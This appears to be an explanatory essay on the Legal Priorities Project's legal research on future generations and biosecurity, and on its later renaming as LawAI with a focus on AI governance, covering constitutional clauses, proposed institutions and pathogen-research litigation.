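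Practice does not follow this order exactly. Winter told Hear This Idea that the strongest actual protection came from clauses that extend environmental rights, as in Germany and Brazil, and that detailed provisions had done worse. The constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provided for funds that nobody ever set up. Winter's best guess was that lawyers should argue that existing fundamental rights apply regardless of time.

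Germany is a good test of that guess. Article 20a makes the state responsible towards future generations but gives them no rights. In the 2021 case, the court held that the climate law left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030, which threatened the later freedom of people already alive. It said that unborn people cannot yet enforce rights. The ruling therefore helps later generations only where their interests coincide with those of today's young. Those interests often coincide on climate change, but may not on a danger two centuries away.

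Constitutions are also short-lived. Winter put their average lifespan at 16 years, so a clause written for people a century from now would have to be kept through about six constitutions. Averchenkova and colleagues add that ordinary legislation is sometimes better because legislators can adapt it, though constitutional clauses have the advantage of being harder to repeal.

### When in doubt, for the future

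Another contribution to the Verfassungsblog symposium proposed a rule for judges called *in dubio pro futura*, or "when in doubt, for the future". Under this rule, when the law allows several acceptable answers, the court should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. The name echoes the criminal law principle *in dubio pro reo*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused.

Suppose a statute lets a laboratory study dangerous viruses if it has "adequate safeguards". A regulator licenses a laboratory that meets the usual industry standard, and a local group sues, arguing that "adequate" means adequate for the worst plausible accident, which here is a pandemic. The text, the statute's history and earlier cases support both readings equally well. Under the proposed rule, the court would adopt the group's reading and send the licence back to the regulator. If the statute had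 said "industry-standard safeguards", there would be no doubt to resolve and the laboratory would win.

If the laboratory shows that its work could lead to a vaccine against the next pandemic, the court must decide whether stricter safeguards or faster research is better for humanity, and it has little basis for deciding. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody can be sure which ruling favours the distant future, whereas a criminal court always knows which verdict favours the accused.

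The rule also raises a problem of legitimacy, because unelected judges would be deciding a question of policy and would have a reason to find doubt where there is little. A defender can reply that a judge in a truly open case has to choose on some ground anyway, and that the legislature can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. The second point holds for statutes but is much weaker for constitutions, which legislatures cannot easily change. Another post in the symposium suggests a narrower test, under which courts may rule on future affairs to preserve choice. In the invented case, this test would favour stricter safeguards, since a delayed experiment can still go ahead later, while an escaped virus may be impossible to recall.

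### Giving the future a place in government

LPP's series also included proposals for legislatures and governments by two affiliates, Tyler John and William MacAskill. John was head of research at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and MacAskill was a philosopher at Oxford. Their joint chapter also appeared in Cargill and John's essay collection *The Long View* (2021). John and MacAskill blame political short-termism on poor information, weak motivation and institutions that reward quick results, and propose four reforms.

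The most modest proposal is a set of independent research institutes inside government that would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. The American Office of Technology Assessment did similar work from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. In a 1990 review, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. Congress closed it anyway, which suggests that producing useful reports does not protect such an institute when politicians have other priorities.

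The next proposal is a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. Ireland's citizens' assembly, set up in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. John and MacAskill argue that a futures assembly would have authority because it would resemble the population. But it would resemble the present population, and future people could not authorise or correct it. Still, some evidence suggests that a mandate to represent future people changes how members think. Averchenkova and colleagues cite experiments in which people who deliberated as an imagined future generation were more likely to support long-term policies.

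Posterity impact assessments would extend the environmental reviews that many governments already require. Legislators would have to study and publish a bill's long-term effects, and in the strictest version would also pay an insurance premium against expected damage. A British bill of 2020, which did not become law, would have required public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead. To the objection that such forecasts are mostly guesswork, John and MacAskill answer that officials should ignore a distant effect only when they have no reason to think the policy makes it more likely. But under that standard, opponents of almost any bill could find some reason to predict harm in 200 years and demand more study.

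The most radical proposal is an upper house devoted solely to future generations, again with randomly selected members, some of them experts. Bills would need the approval of both houses. Members' pensions would depend on results decades later, perhaps as judged by their successors. The objection from democratic legitimacy is strongest here, because unelected members could block laws that voters want. John and MacAskill reply that the lower house could also block the upper one, and that a constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people. They call the idea speculative and better suited to the coming decades and centuries. Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012, and they take this as a sign that powerful bodies of this kind do not yet survive changes of government.

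Another drawback of a mutual veto is that it cannot make the lower house pass a useful law, although it can stop a harmful one. Livermore saw the same weakness in regulatory review.

In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young*, another paper in LPP's series, John argues that shifting power towards the young would by itself do little to make states less short-sighted. Proposals for such a shift include a lower voting age, youth quotas in parliament, extra weight for younger voters and even taking the vote from the elderly. The rationale is that young people will live to see more of the future. Even a 20-year-old voter is unlikely to be alive in 100 years, however, which supports John's conclusion where the far future is concerned.

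John would instead create a deliberative body of young people who act as surrogates for others and are rewarded or penalized for how their decisions turn out. This gives members a reason to look ahead, but only as far as they expect to live. A 30-year-old who lives to 85 can be rewarded for results over 55 years, which covers much of climate policy but not the period beyond 100 years, where the law professors saw the widest gap. The body might be easier to introduce than votes for teenagers, since reserved seats in parliament for people under 35 were among the more popular ideas in the Institute for Futures Studies' comparison, while lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular.

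## Why the organisation turned to AI and what became of the earlier work

In its annual report for 2022, LPP announced that it would start no new major projects on general legal protection for future generations. The EA Forum's index of posts about the group, *Institute for Law and AI*, dates the report to 2 May 2023. LPP also moved AI to the centre of its research, but it did not announce an end to its work on biological risk.

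### Five reasons for a change of plan

The Legal Priorities Project listed five developments that had made it reconsider how its research could do the most good. The one with the widest effect was that it now expected transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) to arrive much sooner. It admitted it had not anticipated this two and a half years earlier.

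Timing matters because legal scholarship works slowly. Suppose an article takes two years to write and publish and another eight to influence a statute. The statute would have 30 years to help if transformative AI were 40 years away, but would come too late if it were eight years away. LPP therefore planned more reports and short primers for officials, and fewer projects like the survey of law professors, which belonged to a slower plan for building an academic field. It also planned more work on US law, since a short timeline made it more likely that an American company would build transformative AI.

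LPP also saw new interest in AI among policymakers and legal academics after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. The organisation thought this interest could lead to good rules, but that governments might also recognise AI's power, overlook the problem of making it pursue the goals people intend, and pass laws that would be hard to undo.

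Meanwhile, researchers had become more confident about particular measures, such as safety tests for AI models and controls on the computing power needed to train them. This gave lawyers specific proposals to work on.

LPP had two further reasons not to prioritise work on future generations. First, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, LPP found policymakers and legal academics less receptive to openly longtermist work. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, a large funder of longtermist projects. Second, LPP believed it had already gone a long way towards showing that legal protection for future generations was common sense, so it expected further research to add less to knowledge and to its reputation.

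None of the five developments concerned biology. The changes in AI affected biosecurity work only by making AI a better use of the same few researchers' time. Distrust of longtermism was not much of an obstacle to biosecurity work, since people can want to prevent pandemics for the sake of those alive today.

LPP's claim of diminishing returns is the least convincing of the five. Martínez and Winter had concluded from their surveys that supporters should now turn the principle into policy. Drafting a bill or designing a court procedure might still add a lot, even if another survey would not. LPP partly allowed for this by leaving room for "opportunistic" research and policy projects on the subject.

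The new attention to AI is also in some tension with LPP's method, under which a subject becomes less attractive as more people take it up. LPP could reply that few of the newcomers were doing careful legal research on the largest risks. LawAI later cited a gap in rigorous legal research on AI as one of its reasons for specialising.

The order of events suggests that the turn to AI began for reasons that predate ChatGPT and GPT-4. LPP dated the start of this change to 2022, when GPT-4 had not yet been released and ChatGPT was available only for the last month. Conversations with policymakers had already helped LPP revise its priorities in the second half of that year, and Ord's estimates had rated AI a greater risk than engineered pandemics from the beginning. The events of that winter probably sped up a change that was already under way.

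The collapse of FTX could have affected LPP's budget as well as its reception. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the FTX Future Fund had given LPP nearly $1.2 million. That was about three times the combined total from two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (more than $260,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (more than $130,000). But LPP mentioned FTX only as a cause of distrust and did not give lost funding as a reason for turning to AI.

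### A declared stop and a gradual one

The May 2023 announcement makes the end of the research programme on future generations fairly easy to date, though papers already under way continued to appear. The end of the biosecurity work is harder to date, because LPP still listed Prins's report on legal strategies among its ongoing projects. LPP also said that it had found practical legal measures in both AI and biosecurity and would give such measures higher priority in 2023.

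LPP chose to concentrate on existential risks rather than on broader ways of improving the long-term future. This should have helped biosecurity, because engineered pandemics were high on its list of existential risks. But LPP also decided to give AI more weight than the other existential risks, and planned its hiring accordingly. If it had the money, it hoped to recruit a senior researcher in US law to work on advanced AI, or a specialist in drafting legislation, but it did not mention a biosecurity post.

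Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, recommended $170,000 in general support for LPP and still described its research as intended to reduce risks from both AI and biosecurity threats. A public database of grants dates this to June 2023, a month after the annual report, although the description may repeat an older account of LPP's work.

Every item on LawAI's research page from September 2023 to August 2024 concerns AI. This is only weak evidence of when the biosecurity work ended, because LPP had published little on biology since the agenda and kept much of its work internal.

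The group publicly changed its name a few months later, between 28 November 2023 and 7 February 2024. On the first date, a post by Matthijs Maas about three reports on AI governance still linked to LPP's old website. On the second, the group advertised a summer fellowship as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". All the research topics it suggested to fellows concerned AI, and applicants who proposed their own topics had to choose ones that would reduce risks from transformative AI.

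LawAI's later account of the change is much shorter than the one LPP gave in 2023. It says the founders explored subjects "ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design", became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and decided to work on it exclusively. Both accounts cite the importance of AI, but the later one omits FTX, the distrust of longtermism and the expected diminishing returns, and it presents a shift in emphasis as a single decision.

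The group's stated aim also changed. LPP sought to reduce existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations, while LawAI seeks to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law". Concern about hostility to longtermism could explain the change, but LawAI has not given that as its reason.

LawAI's research page also reflects the new focus. In 2026, its entries for March 2021 to September 2022 included the prize essays by Farber and Phillips-Robins on estimating the cost of catastrophes, but none of LPP's working papers on future generations from that period.

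### Judging a law by its most important case

In the 2022 report, LPP also proposed a new way to evaluate laws, the "Most Important Case Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, most of a law's effect on society may come from how well it handles a few extremely important situations, rather than how well it works on average. A "case" here means any situation the law affects, whether or not it reaches a court.

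A hypothetical rule requiring extra safety checks at laboratories costs $50 million a year and prevents $5 million of harm from ordinary accidents. Judged on those accidents alone, it is a bad rule. But if it also lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000, it adds an expected benefit of $1 billion a year, 200 times the benefit from preventing ordinary accidents. If the hypothesis is right, an analyst can concentrate on the pandemic and largely ignore the rest.

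The weakness is that the answer then depends on the hardest number to estimate. If the rule lowers the chance of a pandemic by only one in a million, the extra benefit is $10 million and the rule fails again. Phillips-Robins had warned about the same problem in cost-benefit analysis.

LPP's answer was to experiment with forecasters, who would estimate how a proposed law would change the chance of a specific disaster. It also saw a use for surveys. Judges often give a word the meaning an ordinary reader would, so researchers could test a term such as "existential risk" on judges, officials or the public before lawmakers put it in a statute. If people applied the term to lesser dangers, the drafters could add examples or a minimum level of harm. LPP called this "ex ante ordinary meaning analysis", and it would have been a more direct use of the group's survey methods than asking whether people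 favoured protecting the future.

LPP acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail entirely and expected to spend most of its time on more traditional legal analysis. It also kept the hypothesis separate from the arguments it would make to governments. The hypothesis assumed a longtermist form of cost-benefit analysis, which does not discount the far future in the usual way. LPP noted that Thornley and Shulman recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for public argument.

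LawAI has since stressed a different response to uncertainty. In its *Annual Report 2025*, Winter presents "radical optionality" as the theme for 2026, meaning research and policies that preserve flexibility while nobody knows how AI will develop. For example, a government might hire technical staff and secure the power to collect information before deciding what to regulate. This approach requires less confidence in forecasts of a particular disaster and resembles the 2021 agenda's advice to avoid locking in mistakes.

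### International law, from all existential risks to one

One of LPP's unfinished projects in 2023 was a paper by Villalobos, Maas and Winter, *States must mitigate existential risk under international law*. Its thesis was that states already have this obligation. It was to examine how existing bodies of law address existential risk, how they interact, and their practical implications, including for the United States. LPP said the paper was nearly complete and hoped national governments would use it as a reference.

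If the thesis is correct, advocates can demand action without waiting for a new treaty. Some duties are easy to identify, such as the duty not to develop biological weapons. It is harder to derive a general duty from these specific ones. A lawyer might argue that a state's duty to protect life covers any serious danger it can foresee, including one that could kill everyone. But a duty that broad does not specify how much a government must spend or which research it must restrict. International courts can also usually rule only on states that have accepted their authority.

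A later opinion on climate change gives the general approach some support. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that existing treaties and customary law oblige states to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions. But the court could rely on decades of climate treaties and a strong scientific consensus, and there is no equivalent of either for advanced AI.

LawAI's research pages do not list the paper among items dated from September 2023 to January 2025, but they do list narrower work by two of its three authors, Maas and Villalobos. The two published a report on international AI institutions in September 2023 and, according to LawAI, an article a year later on the prospects for a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the details to later agreements. Villalobos's staff profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative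 describes a forthcoming book that compares several international legal regimes to find principles for governing AI. The method of drawing duties from existing law survived, but Maas and Villalobos now apply it mainly to AI.

### Where biology remains in LawAI's work

The US team's three lines of research at LawAI are institutions and procedures, computing power, and liability and insurance. Its other teams cover EU law and new legal ideas for advanced AI. None of these is a biosecurity programme, and no post title on LawAI's blog from May 2024 to May 2026 mentions biological risk.

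A shortage of people can no longer explain this. The core team had fewer than seven people at the start of 2023, but LawAI's staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025.

Biological risk still comes up as a danger AI could make worse. In 2025 Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Under that chapter, signatories that develop the most advanced models must assess, among other dangers, whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a code does not cover LPP's earlier questions about laboratory accidents, disease surveillance and emergency funding.

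Some of the legal tools in the biology chapter reappear in LawAI's research. The chapter raised questions about how insurance could pay for pandemic response and how law could keep up with changing technology, and LawAI asks similar questions about AI. These questions are common in the regulation of any risky technology, so the resemblance does not show that the biosecurity research shaped the later work.

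### The policy projects

During 2022, LPP did research for three efforts to give future generations more recognition in law or policy. It did not publish this research, and the three efforts ended differently:

| Effort | Outcome | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations | A group of experts adopted them in February 2023 | Not binding; an expert interpretation of human rights law |
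| UK Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill | Parliament did not pass it | None |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations | The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 | Not binding |

LPP said its research had "informed" some policy efforts, most notably the Maastricht Principles. It valued the draft for gathering obligations relevant to existential risk in one document, including early warning systems and the reduction of risks from biological weapons and AI. Without the research itself, outsiders cannot tell which passages, if any, LPP changed. LPP did not say whether its research had also informed the bill or the declaration.

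LPP's caution about policy work also limited the credit it could expect. It said it would join existing efforts but not start its own, and only where the possible benefits were high and the risk of harm was low, because it worried about the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when several groups can each act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, even if the others think the action is harmful. Consulting the others first reduces this danger, but it also makes any one group's contribution harder to identify.

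### Where the people went

Several people behind the earlier research moved into AI governance. Leonie Koessler, who had counted constitutional clauses with Renan Araújo, joined Jonas Schuett (who now publishes as Jonas Freund) at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Araújo became a research manager at the think tank Rethink Priorities and by August 2024 had co-written a paper on international scientific assessments of AI's risks. Mackenzie Arnold, who announced LPP's competition on cost-benefit analysis, became LawAI's director of US policy. Cullen O'Keefe left OpenAI to direct LawAI's research.

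Martínez, who led many of the surveys with Winter, is now at the University of Chicago. Winter still directs LawAI and is an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. These moves helped spread LPP's interest in long-term risk, but they also took both researchers away from the subject of their constitutional study.

### Pathogen research in court

The idea of using lawsuits to reduce biological risk continued elsewhere. Open Philanthropy recommended $34,000 for LPP for research on litigation in South Asia that could advance pandemic prevention, animal rights and AI safety. In the United States, LASST began filing briefs in cases over the origin of COVID-19. It wanted judges to avoid writing opinions that would protect dangerous research in future cases, but did not seek to change who won.

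Its first brief, in 2024, concerned a New York case in which people who had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it sued EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation. One of their claims relied on strict liability, under which someone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. The textbook example is blasting with dynamite. The trial court rejected the comparison with blasting, reasoning that laboratory accidents are rare, reasonable care can control the risks and the research has great value to society.

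LASST feared that later courts would read this as exempting all scientific research from strict liability. In a brief supported by three experts on pathogens and biosecurity, it argued that accidents are more common than the court believed and that the dangers of some experiments almost certainly outweigh their benefits. It asked the appeal court to let judges consider each research project on its facts. LASST thought this especially important for privately funded laboratories, because most federal oversight of enhanced pathogens then applied only to federally funded research.

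Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the disease came from the laboratory. The deterrent effect is also limited by how much the laboratory or its insurer can pay. A laboratory with $100 million in assets and insurance faces the same maximum loss whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance could help by making insurers check safety before an accident, though no insurer could cover a global pandemic in full.

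LASST's strategy resembles the one LPP had studied, but its account of the project does not mention LPP or Prins's research. LPP had kept its litigation reports internal, which limited what other lawyers could learn from them.
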